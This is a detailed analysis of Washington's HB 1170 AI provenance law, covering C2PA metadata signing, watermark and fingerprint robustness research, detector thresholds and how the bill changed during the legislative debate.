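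**Restoring an old recording.** Removing hiss from a 1930s song needs no mark, because the list names both denoising and background noise removal. A system that does nothing else is exempt anyway. Filling a gap with newly generated singing probably does need a mark, because that part of the performance never happened. Some restoration tools rebuild the whole sound instead of subtracting the noise. Their output is almost entirely new data, but under the meaning test it should not need a mark if listeners hear the same performance.

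Adding colour to an old film is a harder restoration case. It is a change to "color", but the system has to guess whether a dress was red or green. European regulators' draft guidelines required a mark on colourised images, according to the law firm Covington, but the final guidelines exempt them. Washington's law probably doesn't require a mark either, because of the word "color", unless the chosen colour itself conveys a message, as it might on a flag or uniform.

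The act does not forbid companies from marking borderline edits to be safe. But if a photo-editing program marks every brightened photo as AI-altered, people will learn to ignore its marks.

### Older files and users outside Washington

The act has no rule about files made before it takes effect on 1 February 2027. Courts generally presume that a new law governs only later conduct, so companies almost certainly don't have to find and mark their old output. A picture that a user generates in January and downloads from the company's website in March is a little less clear, because the company still holds the file and could add a mark. But the duty most naturally applies when the system creates the picture, which in this example was before the law took effect.

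The age of the original doesn't matter if the alteration is new. A family photograph from 1950 needs a mark if an AI system adds another person to it in March 2027. The law also has no exception for older AI models, so a system released in 2025 must mark what it produces from February 2027 onward.

The law is less clear about its geographic reach. A system's maker is a covered provider only if consumers in Washington can access the system, but the duty to mark applies to "any" covered content, with no stated limit on where the user is. Read literally, that includes a picture that someone in Ohio makes for a friend in Berlin. A company could argue that a state law is presumably meant to protect that state's residents, and that this picture has nothing to do with Washington. But a fake made in Ohio can reach a phone in Spokane within seconds, and a law that didn't cover it would do little to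 protect people there.

A case about content with no link to Washington seems unlikely, so the question may stay unanswered for some time. Most companies would find it simpler to mark everything than to check each user's location, especially if other places require similar marks.

The content must be created or materially altered by the provider's system and also be "subject to the terms of this chapter". The second condition is circular, because the section that contains it determines which content is subject to the chapter. The environment committee's rewrite added the phrase and already excluded business-to-business uses, so the phrase was probably a clumsy reminder that exclusions elsewhere in the act still apply. A company might argue that the phrase sets a geographic limit, so that content made in Ohio isn't "subject to" a Washington law. That argument is weak, because the chapter contains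 no geographic limit for the phrase to refer to.

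## How provenance data is attached, read and lost

HB 1170 allows two kinds of mark, metadata and watermarks. Metadata can hold a detailed record but is easily lost, while a watermark survives many ordinary changes but holds very little information. A company can also keep a log of what its system makes, and may be able to use it to identify a picture that has lost both marks.

### Signing a record

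The best-known standard for this kind of metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and HB 1170 refers to it. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (December 2025), sets out the steps in detail. C2PA's shorter explainer for the current version, 2.4, describes the same sequence.

Suppose again that someone generates a picture of a flooded street in Seattle. The generator's software would:

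1. Write statements about the picture, which the specification calls assertions. One might be that a generative AI system created it.
2. Compute a hash of the picture, a short code calculated from the file's bytes, and add it to the statements. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash.
3. List all the statements in a document called a claim.
4. Sign the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
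5. Attach the statements, claim and signature to the file as one package, the C2PA manifest.

The manifest includes a hash of the file's bytes, but it usually sits inside that same file, so adding it would change the hash. The software therefore reserves space for the manifest, hashes everything else, and fills in the space afterward.

When the friend who received the picture opens it in a program that supports the standard, the program recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. It then checks the signature using the signer's public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them. Finally, it checks the signer's certificate, a digital document in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to the signer. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts.

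Certificates expire, so the specification recommends adding a time-stamp from an independent service to show that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. Companies covered by HB 1170 would be wise to add a time-stamp, since people may want to check a picture years after it was made.

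### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the friend knows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since it was signed. C2PA calls it "practically impossible" for a different file to match the same record, by accident or by design.

A signed statement can still be false. The specification separates the signer's own statements from "gathered" ones that come from elsewhere, such as text a user typed, which the signer doesn't vouch for. If the user captions the picture "Pioneer Square, 12 January", the AI company vouches that its system made the picture, but not that the place or date is right. A dishonest signer could also lie in its own statements, so relying on them requires trusting the signer.

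A failed check is much less informative. When a messaging app recompresses the picture, its bytes change and the hash no longer matches, just as after a malicious edit. Cropping the picture in software that doesn't support the standard has the same effect. If someone then opens the cropped picture in a program that does support the standard and saves a newly signed copy, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, even though the record doesn't include it.

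Media often has no provenance record to check. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't inherit the original's manifest, and anyone can deliberately delete a manifest. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without these records.

### How a watermark works

Google had applied its SynthID watermarking system to more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Google DeepMind team that built the system.

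SynthID consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After the image generator finishes a picture, the encoder changes many of the picture's pixels very slightly to hide a pattern that depends on the picture. The decoder later examines a copy and scores how likely it is to contain the pattern. The decoder can also read a short message from the pattern, such as a number that identifies the model.

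Google trains the decoder to find the pattern even after compression, cropping or a change of colour, and the encoder to keep the pattern invisible. These goals conflict because strengthening the pattern makes it easier to detect but also more visible. A longer message makes both goals harder to meet.

SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, can hide 136 bits (ones and zeros) in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or one bit for nearly 2,000 pixels. Because each bit is spread over so many pixels, no pixel has to change much, and the decoder can often still read the bit when damage has changed many of them. But 136 bits can hold less than a typical sentence of text, so the watermark can't contain an editing history.

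Some images have very little room for a hidden watermark. Gowal and colleagues mention logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images, and note that a provider can choose not to watermark the hardest cases. A company covered by HB 1170 that leaves these images unwatermarked would have to use metadata or argue that marking them isn't technically reasonable.

Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't strengthen the watermark in a picture that is already on somebody's phone. Pictures marked in February 2027 will therefore keep any weakness the encoder had that month.

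### How a detector decides

A detector has to decide how much of a pattern is enough. Imagine a simple watermark with a known sequence of 64 bits, where the detector declares the mark present if at least 48 of the bits it reads match. An unmarked image contains no message, but the detector still reads 64 bits from it, and each one matches by chance half the time. The probability of a false alarm is then the same as that of getting at least 48 heads in 64 coin tosses:

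P = [C(64,48) + C(64,49) + … + C(64,64)] / 2^64 ≈ 0.000039

Here C(64,48) is the number of ways to choose which 48 bits match. The result is about 3.9 in 100,000, or roughly 390 false alarms in 10 million unmarked images.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more marked images. The last column of this table assumes that compression has damaged a marked image so badly that the detector reads each bit correctly only 80% of the time.

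| Matches required | False alarms in 10 million unmarked images | Damaged marked images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 44 of 64 | About 18,000 | 99% |
| 48 of 64 | About 390 | 87% |
| 51 of 64 | About 9 | 60% |
| 56 of 64 | About 0.003 | 8% |

The best threshold depends partly on how rare marked images are. Suppose a website checks 10 million unmarked images and 1,000 marked ones that have been damaged. With a threshold of 48, it finds about 870 of the marked images and wrongly flags 390 others, so almost a third of its alarms are false. With a threshold of 51, it finds only about 600, but fewer than 2% of its alarms are false. A website that publicly labels people's photographs should probably use the higher threshold, even though it misses more marked images.

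The coin-toss calculation is an approximation, because the bits a decoder reads from real unmarked images are not always evenly split or independent. Gowal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by running the detector on a large set of real images, both marked and unmarked. They also let the detector abstain when the evidence is unclear, which is sensible for a tool whose answer might damage someone's reputation.

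*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared openly available methods and found that the rule for deciding whether an image is marked can matter more than the watermark. The decoder for TrustMark, an image watermark, reports a mark whenever it can correct what it reads into any valid message. The researchers tested 85 unmarked images, each unaltered and after three ordinary changes, and the decoder gave a false alarm on 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant. When they checked the same readings against one expected message, there were no false alarms. But 85 images are far too few to prove that false alarms are rare. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,688 images with no false alarms.

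### Tests with everyday changes

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday changes, including rotation, compression, filters and added text. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each change was random, and 99.72% when every change was at its strongest. The next best method, WAM, detected 90.6% and 83.4%.

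These are excellent results, but they come from Google's own tests. Google chose the 30 changes and had trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of alterations, which probably gave SynthID an advantage. At the test's false alarm rate, the detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of 10 million unmarked images. A public detector would probably need a stricter threshold and would then miss somewhat more marked images.

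In their comparison, which did not include SynthID, Kazempourradi and colleagues applied 14 changes to each of 85 images. They work for a company that develops provenance software, though it made none of the methods they tested. Most of the methods they rated as usable handled compression, resizing and blurring well. After typical JPEG compression, for example, a method called PixelSeal still had 98.8% of its bits correct.

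The methods differed far more after cropping. When only the middle half of each side was kept, a quarter of the picture, readings from TrustMark and another method, Video Seal, were no better than guessing. PixelSeal still had 83% of its bits correct, and WAM had 96%. TrustMark showed a similar weakness in Google's test, which makes it somewhat less likely that the result depends on one laboratory's choices.

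How well an audio watermark survives depends a lot on which frequencies it uses. Researchers tested two versions of AudioSeal, a watermark designed for cloned speech, and both survived MP3 compression almost perfectly. They then reduced the recordings to roughly telephone quality, which removes frequencies above about 4 kHz. The version that keeps most of its signal below 2 kHz still had 99.9% of its bits correct. The other version uses frequencies between 4 and 6 kHz, and its readings were no better than guessing. A company that offers voice cloning should therefore test its watermark over a telephone line, since many people would hear a fake voice that way.

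The evidence on video is thinner because the comparison tested only six video clips, each 2.5 seconds long. At their default strength, PixelSeal and Video Seal each recovered fewer than 95% of the watermark's bits correctly on one clip after ordinary compression. Doubling the strength fixed this but made the watermark more visible.

### Finding a lost record

A watermark can also help recover a signed record that has become separated from its picture. Before releasing the picture, the company stores a copy of the manifest online and hides the copy's reference number in the watermark. If a website later strips the metadata, a program can read the number from the pixels and fetch the manifest. C2PA calls a record that people can recover this way "durable".

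Somebody has to run that store for as long as people might want to check the picture, and IPTC (2025), a standards body for the news media, points out this cost in its slides. HB 1170's basic marking duty does not require keeping such a store.

Reading a reference number from a watermark is harder than detecting the watermark, because one wrong digit leads to the wrong record or to none. At the setting that Kazempourradi and colleagues rated best overall, PixelSeal passed the detection test on every image after typical JPEG compression, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the images. TrustMark includes extra bits for correcting errors, and at its default strength it recovered the whole message every time.

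AudioSeal's message is only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 different numbers. A popular voice generator would quickly run out of them, but it could still use the message to identify the company or the model.

The recovered manifest also needs checking. Its hash was computed from the original file and won't match a recompressed copy, so the program can't use it to confirm that the manifest belongs to the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise treating the manifest as a likely match that someone should confirm, for instance by comparing the picture with the manifest's thumbnail.

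### Logs of fingerprints

A company can also recognise its pictures without hiding anything in them. For each picture it generates, it computes a fingerprint (a compact description of how the picture looks) and saves it in a log. To check a picture later, it computes that picture's fingerprint and searches the log for a close match. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint changes very little when someone compresses or resizes the picture. A log by itself probably wouldn't satisfy HB 1170, because it puts nothing in the file.

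Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image-fingerprinting methods by searching a log of 98,985 product photographs with copies altered in 35 ways. They set each method to allow only one false match in 10 million comparisons. The best method matched 75.5% of the altered copies. DINOv2, the best method licensed for commercial use, matched 65.0%, and PDQ, which is simpler and widely used, matched 49.5%. When copies were cropped to 70% of their width and height, PDQ never ranked the right picture first, while a smaller version of DINOv2 ranked it first 91% of the time.

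Each search compares a picture with every entry in the log, so the number of false matches grows with the log. At a rate of one false match in 10 million comparisons, a log of about 100,000 entries gives one false match for every hundred unrelated pictures. A log of ten billion entries, roughly the number of images and frames that Google has watermarked, would give a thousand false matches for every unrelated picture. Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time, which makes the log smaller but means that the company can no longer recognise its older pictures.

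A log can also cause a real photograph to be mistaken for an AI-made one. Suppose someone asks an AI system to add smoke to a small part of a real photograph of a building, and the company logs the result. The untouched original looks nearly the same, so it could match the log. Tests suggest this is a real risk. When an edit covered 1% of the picture, one leading fingerprint still matched the edited version to the original 99% of the time. The company could reduce the risk by also logging the photograph the user uploaded, but that would mean keeping data about users' private pictures.

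Fingerprints can reveal something about a picture too. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct small images from fingerprints alone, and these often had recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. They recommend keeping the raw fingerprints on the company's servers and publishing only a version scrambled with a secret key.

Watermarks and fingerprints often fail on different pictures, so using both helps somewhat. In a test on altered images, the TrustMark watermark recovered its message from 62%, the DINOv2 fingerprint identified 61%, and at least one of them worked on 69%. The AudioSeal watermark recovered its message from 24% of altered sound recordings, the Chromaprint fingerprint identified 67%, and at least one worked on 71%. The Video Seal watermark passed its test on 92% of altered video clips, and fingerprints added almost nothing.

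### What survives, and who can read it

| | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Lost | Probably survives if the picture fills the screen | Probably still matches if the picture fills the screen |
| Recompression | Lost or no longer valid | Survives with good methods | Usually still matches |
| Cropping | Lost or no longer valid | Depends on the method and the size of the crop | Depends on the method and the size of the crop |
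| Deliberate removal | Very easy | Possible with some skill | Possible for someone who knows the method |
| Who can read it | Anyone with C2PA software | Anyone with the right detector | The company that keeps the log, or anyone it lets search |

The screenshot row is partly an inference. Kazempourradi and colleagues pasted each picture into a mock phone screen, and in the combined test neither TrustMark nor DINOv2 worked on the resulting images. A screenshot that shows only the picture is closer to resizing and recompression, which good watermarks survive.

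The right detector may be hard to find. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods for recovering lost records had 53 entries, 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. Someone with an unfamiliar picture would need to know which ones to try, and some detectors are not public. In October 2025, Google offered SynthID's image detector only to "trusted testers".

Limiting access to a detector can improve security, because people who can study it closely can learn to defeat it. But a watermark that only the company can read does little for users, whom HB 1170 is meant to help. A reasonable compromise is a public website that checks pictures but limits how many each person can submit.

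### Deliberate removal and forgery

Designers can train a watermarking system to withstand accidental damage from everyday changes, but someone who wants to remove a watermark can keep trying until something works. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. They say SynthID withstands some weaker attacks that use AI to redraw a picture, but they don't report how often removal or forgery succeeds.

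Redrawing is a particularly difficult threat to watermarks. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) points out that it produces a new image with the same content rather than a damaged copy. Surviving compression is therefore little evidence that a watermark will survive redrawing. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier research proving that such attacks can remove invisible watermarks from pixels. Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin would also choose a tool that doesn't add its own mark.

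The same researchers attacked fingerprints directly, using 100 photographs in each test. When the attacker knew the method, changes too small to see stopped DINOv2 from recognising any of the photographs. PDQ failed to recognise 22% of photographs after the smallest changes, and 97% when the attacker could change the pixels somewhat more.

Forgery means making an unrelated picture match a company's record, and it could be more harmful than removal. Someone could use it to discredit a real photograph of a crime by making it look AI-made. In the tests, forgery succeeded for 87% of pictures against the fingerprint that was best at finding altered copies, but for at most 6% against PDQ. A company may therefore have to choose a fingerprint for its log that is worse at recognising altered pictures to get better protection against forgery.

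Signed metadata is much harder to forge, because an attacker would need the company's private key or a fraudulent certificate. For watermarks, Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company recognise a picture as its own only if it has the right watermark and matches the company's log. This would stop many forgeries, but the company would fail to recognise its own picture if either the watermark or the log entry were missing.

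## What providers must do, and which duties were removed from the bill

No known mark survives everything that people can do to a file, and HB 1170 doesn't require one that does. In the Washington State Legislature's final text, section 2 sets three requirements for a covered provider:

1. Include provenance data in the images, video and audio that its system creates or materially alters, "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable".
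2. Ensure that the data "must allow a user to assess" whether the provider's system created or materially altered the content.
3. Use "commercially and technically reasonable methods" to make the data "difficult to remove or tamper with".

Section 2 requires no visible label, so a company can comply without changing how a picture looks. The section puts no duty on anyone else. A user can delete the data from a file, and a social network can discard it during an upload, without breaking this law.

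### How far "reasonable" goes

The act doesn't define "commercially and technically reasonable". Because of the word "and", a company must include data only to the extent that doing so is both commercially and technically reasonable. It doesn't have to add a mark that is ruinously expensive or doesn't work.

The phrase "to the extent" makes this duty a matter of degree, so a company that can't watermark a flat logo should still add metadata if it can.

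It is unclear whether a court should judge cost by the company's means or by the industry's. A ten-person startup with two million users couldn't be expected to develop its own version of SynthID. But it could adopt the C2PA specification or an openly available watermark, so it would struggle to argue that all marking is unreasonable. The standard may also become stricter without any change to the text, since a company can't easily call a method unreasonable when most of its competitors use it.

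The managers of a video generator might argue that marking its videos would drive users to a rival that doesn't mark them. This excuse is harder to dismiss, because losing customers is a commercial reason in the ordinary sense. Some of those users may be designers who would rather not reveal their methods, but others will want to pass off AI video as real. A court should give the argument little weight, because otherwise the law would be weakest for the products that most need regulating.

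The House version, in the Washington State Legislature's second substitute text, also had softening language, but in different places. It required a hidden mark without exception. Only the details in the mark were subject to what was "technically feasible and reasonable", and only its resistance to removal depended on technical feasibility. A company could not omit the mark because of cost. The enacted standard limits the duty to include a hidden mark, which is probably a bigger concession than the loss of the optional visible label.

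### What a user must be able to learn

The second requirement comes from the floor amendment by Senator Liias (2026). It nearly repeats a passage in the House version, which required a detection tool that "allows a user to assess" whether the provider's system had created or altered a file. The amendment replaces "tool" with "provenance data" and adds "materially". The Senate thus dropped the tool but required the data to serve much the same purpose.

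This rules out some marks that carry very little information, such as a file's creation date and pixel dimensions. That metadata doesn't help anyone assess whether a particular company's AI made the picture, though a company might have argued that it helps to verify the file's history.

A generic "made with AI" tag probably doesn't meet the requirement either, because the sentence refers to "the covered provider's" system. The amendment's official effect note refers only to content that "AI" created or altered, and the Washington State Legislature's Senate staff report refers to "an AI system". A company could cite both in defence of a generic tag, but a court would start with the enacted words, which are more specific. The difference matters little to most viewers, who mainly want to know whether AI made the picture.

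The word "user" is ambiguous here. Elsewhere in the act, it means a person who uses the generator and so counts towards the million-user threshold. If it meant that here, the provider would have to inform only the person who requested the picture, who already knows where it came from. The sentence makes sense only if "user" includes people who receive the picture. The House version used the word both for people who make content and for people who check it, which probably explains the ambiguity.

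"Assess" is a weaker standard than "determine," the word Summit Law Group uses to describe the duty, so a detector that reports a high likelihood should be enough to let users assess the origin of content. The requirement has to concern files that the provider's system made or altered. It cannot require that users be able to rule a company out, because a camera photograph contains no data from any AI provider.

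The Liias sentence doesn't mention reasonableness. The House staff report on the bill as finally passed combines the first two requirements into one sentence that opens with the reasonableness phrase, while the Senate staff report keeps them separate, as the act does. If the phrase covers both requirements, a company that finds readable data too costly could include data that only its own engineers can read. If it covers only the duty to include data, any data the company includes must be usable. The act's separate sentence and plain "must" favour the stricter reading. Even under that reading, the sentence doesn't apply when a company can't reasonably mark a file at all, because the file then has no data to make usable.

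### The clause on technical standards

Under the rule on removal, using "a commonly supported technical standard for watermarking or metadata", such as the C2PA specification, "is considered compliant". A company that follows such a standard therefore doesn't have to prove that its marks are hard to remove.

The shortcut applies only to "this subsection", meaning subsection 2, which contains only the rule on removal and tampering. It does not cover the Liias sentence or the duty to include data, which are both in subsection 1. The next two subsections refer to "this section", so the drafters evidently distinguished between the two terms.

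The order of events supports this reading. The clause first appeared in the environment committee's February draft (Washington State Legislature, 2026) and was unchanged in the Ways and Means text that senators had before them on 4 March (Washington State Legislature, 2026). Liias's amendment put the new sentence in subsection 1 rather than beside the shortcut in subsection 2.

Suppose a company attaches a valid C2PA manifest to each picture, but the manifest records only the date. The company complies with subsection 2 because it has used the standard. It still violates subsection 1 because nobody can learn from the manifest whether the company's AI made the picture.

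The act oddly treats the use of C2PA metadata as satisfying a duty to make data "difficult to remove", even though a screenshot loses that metadata. The clause makes more sense for tampering, because a signature reveals later changes to the record. It is probably meant to give providers certainty, since an engineer can check whether a product follows a specification, while people can disagree about what counts as "difficult". But it also gives providers less reason to add a watermark as well as metadata. Summit Law Group's advice to build "durable technical solutions" is sensible but goes beyond what this clause requires.

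"Commonly supported" is also undefined. A company could argue that standard metadata fields qualify because many photo programs can read them, even though they have no signature and anyone can edit them. The better reading is that the standard must offer some real protection, since C2PA is the only example in the clause and the subsection is about preventing removal and tampering.

Watermarks raise a different difficulty, because the best-known ones belong to individual companies. SynthID is widespread, but it's a Google product and not obviously a "standard". A company that relies on its own watermark may have to show that its methods are reasonable without being able to point to a standard. Good test results would help considerably.

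### Whether metadata alone is enough

A company that attaches a complete C2PA manifest but no watermark complies with the rule on removal. Section 2 leaves open whether the company also complies with the Liias sentence. This is the section's most important open question because so many apps and websites discard metadata.

Two provisions support the reading that metadata alone is enough. The definition of provenance data covers data embedded in the content "or" included in its metadata, and the standards clause also treats watermarking and metadata as alternatives. On this reading, a company complies if the file leaves its system with a record that anyone can read using suitable software, and it is not responsible for what a messaging app later does to the file. The Liias sentence would still have a purpose, because it controls what the record must reveal.

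The opposing argument starts with viewers, most of whom receive a copy of the picture that has already passed through an app or a website. If the provenance data is gone by then, it doesn't "allow" them to assess anything. A large AI company knows this when it chooses its method. If it could add a watermark at little cost, then marking "to the extent" reasonable arguably includes the watermark. The reasonableness phrase can therefore expand a company's duty as well as limit it.

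Metadata alone is probably enough. The text repeatedly presents metadata and watermarks as alternatives, and it deals with loss only in subsection 2, where the shortcut applies. But a company that switched off a working watermark to save a little money would be taking a risk.

Using only a watermark is riskier if the company keeps the detector to itself. Users cannot assess a signal that only the company can read, so such a watermark seems not to satisfy the Liias sentence under either reading. The company would have to open a detector to the public or supply one to services that people can use. The law could therefore lead to something like the detection tool that senators removed, but only for companies that choose watermarks without readable metadata.

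### Personal information and trade secrets

Section 2 cannot require a provider to include information about "an identified or reasonably identifiable individual". So a company does not have to put a customer's name, email address or account number into a picture. It can probably also leave out a serial number if its own records would link that number to one customer.

This limits what the state can demand but doesn't prohibit companies from adding such information voluntarily. To help the police trace abusive pictures, a company could hide an account number in every file without violating HB 1170, although other privacy laws might apply. The House version gave users more protection because it called for personal details in the hidden mark only if the user had "affirmatively chosen" to add them.

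Under Section 3, the act does not require disclosure of trade secrets, or of confidential or proprietary information about the "design or use" of an AI system. A watermark's secret key is one example, since publishing it would help forgers. This protection is a weak reason to keep users from checking pictures, because a website can give a yes-or-no answer without revealing how its detector works.

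The word "use" is harder to interpret. A mark reveals that somebody used an AI system to make a picture, which an advertising studio might well consider confidential. If section 3 protected that fact, the exception would cancel the marking duty. Courts avoid readings that defeat a law's main purpose, so the phrase more likely refers to things like how many people use a system or what they type into it.

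### The duties that senators removed

The environment committee's rewrite removed the requirements for a free detection tool, an optional visible label and a detailed hidden notice, along with the rules for licensees. Some of these requirements were already weaker by the time the bill reached the Senate. The table includes the version the House technology committee approved in January 2025, as described in the Washington State Legislature's first House report.

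| | January 2025 text | House version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free detection tool | Required | Required | Not required |
| Visible label | Offered to the user | Offered to the user | Not required |
| Details in the hidden mark | Prescribed list | Prescribed list | None prescribed |
| Resistance to removal | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", if feasible | "Difficult to remove or recoverable", if feasible | Reasonable methods or a common standard |
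| Licensees that disable marking | Provider must revoke the licence | Provider must revoke it within 96 hours | No rule |
| Start | 90 days after the session | 1 January 2028 | 1 February 2027 |

The most useful duty removed from the bill was the requirement to provide a detection tool. Anyone could have uploaded a file or pasted a link to see any origin data the tool found. Providers would also have had to let people use the tool without visiting the company's website, for instance through a programming interface that other software could use automatically. A newspaper or a charity could have built a single page that checked a picture with every covered provider. Providers could have limited access to protect their systems' security, but they could not have kept submitted files longer than necessary.

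The visible label was much weaker than its sponsor suggested. After the House vote, Representative Shavers said that if AI made or changed something, "people deserve a clear notice. Every time" (Washington House Democrats, *House Passes Shavers' bill on AI content notification*, 2026). The House version only required companies to offer a label, and the person making the content decided whether to use it. The public lost little when this option was removed, because someone creating a fake to deceive others would decline the label and an honest creator can write a caption without any law.

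The hidden notice, or latent disclosure, had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date of marking, and a unique identifier. A company could put these in the file or link to a permanent web page that contained them. The date would sometimes have been useful. For example, a viewer who learned that an AI system marked a photograph in 2028 would have reason to doubt that it showed a 2019 protest. The enacted law lets a company include a date but doesn't require one.

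The licence rule covered companies that build products on somebody else's model. If a provider learned that a licensee had modified the system so it could no longer add the hidden notice, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Four days is very little time if the cause is a software fault and thousands of customers depend on the product, so a short repair period would have been fairer. The enacted law has neither the deadline nor a milder substitute, which leaves a gap for licensed models.

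Senators also deleted a protection that was in the House version. Under it, a provider that had used accepted methods to preserve a mark did not violate the law merely because the mark disappeared unintentionally. The reasonableness standard now provides most of that protection.

Sanford, Axios and Secret Seattle, a local news and events site, wrongly reported that the new law requires a detection tool. The Washington State Legislature's list of the Senate's changes explicitly includes the removal of the detection tool requirements. Axios combined the tool requirement from earlier versions of the bill with the reasonableness phrase, which appears only in the Senate's text. Nickelsburg and The Spokesman-Review correctly described a duty to make content traceable or to include provenance data, and neither mentioned a tool.

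### One suspicious video under the two versions

Suppose a parent in Tacoma receives a video in which a school principal appears to mock a disabled student. A stranger made the video with a large company's video generator and sent it through a messaging app. The app compressed the video and removed its metadata, but a watermark survived.

Under the House version, the parent would have seen no visible label, because the stranger had no reason to add one. The parent could have uploaded the video to the company's free tool, but might have had to try several companies' tools, or a page that queried them all, without knowing which generator the stranger used. The right tool would have found the watermark and reported any origin data it contained or linked to, such as the system's name and the date. The parent could then have shown the school and the other families good evidence that the video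 was AI-made.

The enacted law gives the parent fewer ways to check the video. Free C2PA software finds no record because the messaging app discarded it, and the company may have met all its obligations just by attaching that record. A watermark helps only if the company added one and lets the public check it. Some companies will do so, partly because California's law calls for a verification tool, but HB 1170 doesn't guarantee it. Otherwise, the parent can trace the video back towards its source and ask for the original file, but that source is a stranger who is unlikely to cooperate.

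If the parent had received the original file with its metadata intact, the two versions would have produced similar results. C2PA software can show who signed the record, so the House version's tool would have added convenience but little information.

In other cases, the enacted law is better for the parent. It requires a mark if the video came from a specialist generator with five million users and $100 million in revenue, while the House version required neither a mark nor a tool. It also clearly covers real footage of the principal that the stranger altered with AI to add new words. The House version required its hidden notice only in content that AI had "created", even though its tool was supposed to recognise altered content too. The House version also would not have helped a parent who receives the video in the summer of 2027, because it would not have taken effect until 2028.

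### The dispute over feasibility

At the first House hearing, on 17 January 2025, opponents argued that the bill "requires technology that does not exist", according to the legislature's report. The opponents included Kelly Fukai of the Washington Technology Industry Association and Rose Feliciano of TechNet. Supporters, including Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that large companies had already implemented the bill's requirements. The report combines each side's testimony, so it isn't clear which witness made which point.

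Both sides overstated their case. Opponents were right that any watermark can be removed, but the bill required permanence only where technically feasible. Large companies had begun marking content, as supporters said, but the public could not always check for those marks. In October 2025, nine months after the hearing, Google still restricted its SynthID image detector to selected testers.

A year later, Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association told the same committee, "There's no single reliable way today to detect AI content across formats" (Goldstein-Street, 2026, *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI*). That is a fair description of the technology, but the bill only ever required each company to recognise content from its own system, which it could mark in advance. This is much easier than detecting all AI content, and Google's tests on images suggest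 that a well-funded company can solve most of the problem, though the evidence for video and audio is less reassuring.

Max Martin of the Association of Washington Business also opposed the bill at that hearing on 14 January 2026. According to the Washington State Legislature's report, opponents testified that companies were "moving away from watermarking". This is hard to reconcile with the more than ten billion images and video frames that Google had watermarked by then. The opponents' point that accuracy varies between methods was stronger, since cropping defeats some watermarks and barely affects others.

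On the other side, Jaisimha told the committee that "things have only been worse" since the 2025 hearing. Yale Moon, a high school senior who makes AI images as a hobby, asked for a "clear borderline" between real and artificial content. Both argued for acting soon, but neither addressed whether the required tools would work.

On 13 February, Representative Penner (2026) offered an amendment to suspend the duties until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a final standard for hidden provenance data. The House rejected it. A federal standard would have given companies a clear target, but the amendment set no deadline, so a slow agency could have delayed the law indefinitely. The Senate later chose to rely on standards that industry already supports.

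The debate resumed before the Senate's environment committee on 20 February. Jaisimha and Steve Wimmer spoke in favour for the Transparency Coalition, as did Carissa Larsen of the Washington State Labor Council. The Washington State Legislature's report summarises supporters as saying that the bill was "completely technically feasible" and that companies had begun to implement California's law. Harris and Martin opposed the bill again. The objections that day were less about watermarks than about undefined terms, timing and California's unsettled rules.

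Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, raised a related concern with Sanford, saying that complying in one state while breaking another's law would be "an impossible place to be". Contradictory rules would create that problem, but provenance laws mostly overlap, and adding extra data for one state rarely violates another's law. The House version also accepted a detection tool built to satisfy a different law, if it was reasonably similar. Downey's concern is easier to defend on the ground that different definitions add legal costs.

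### How the industry's positions changed

The witness lists show how quickly the two technology groups changed sides.

| Hearing | Washington Technology Industry Association | TechNet | Association of Washington Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025, House technology | Against | Against | Did not testify |
| 14 January 2026, House technology | Against | Took no side | Against |
| 26 January 2026, House appropriations | Against | Did not testify | Did not testify |
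| 20 February 2026, Senate environment | Against | Did not testify | Against |
| 27 February 2026, Senate Ways and Means | In favour | In favour | Did not testify |

Harris, the only witness at the January appropriations hearing, welcomed some of the House committee's changes but objected that new definitions were ambiguous and asked for the older terms. The Senate's return to a user count is consistent with that request, although the staff summary doesn't identify which definitions Harris meant.

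The environment committee made the decisive change between 20 and 27 February, when it replaced the House version. Harris had already testified in favour of the rewritten bill when Sanford's article quoting Harris's word "unworkable" appeared on 2 March.

The rewrite moved the bill's effective date from January 2028 to February 2027, 11 months earlier. Supporters at the Ways and Means hearing still praised the "delayed effective date" for giving developers time to comply. If the industry groups accepted a much earlier date, they must have cared more about the duties than the timetable.

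By the end of that week, companies no longer had to run a public tool or police their licensees, and they could satisfy the removal rule by following a common standard. Watermarking technology had not changed, so marks were as easy to remove as before and there was still no single method for every format. Harris's technical objections were genuine, but they were about being held responsible for results. The enacted law mostly holds companies responsible for reasonable effort, which many of the largest were already making.

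The Association of Washington Business's position is less clear. It did not testify on the rewritten bill. Washington Retail, which ended up neutral, names it among the business groups that worked with Shavers on improvements, but that does not mean it endorsed the bill.

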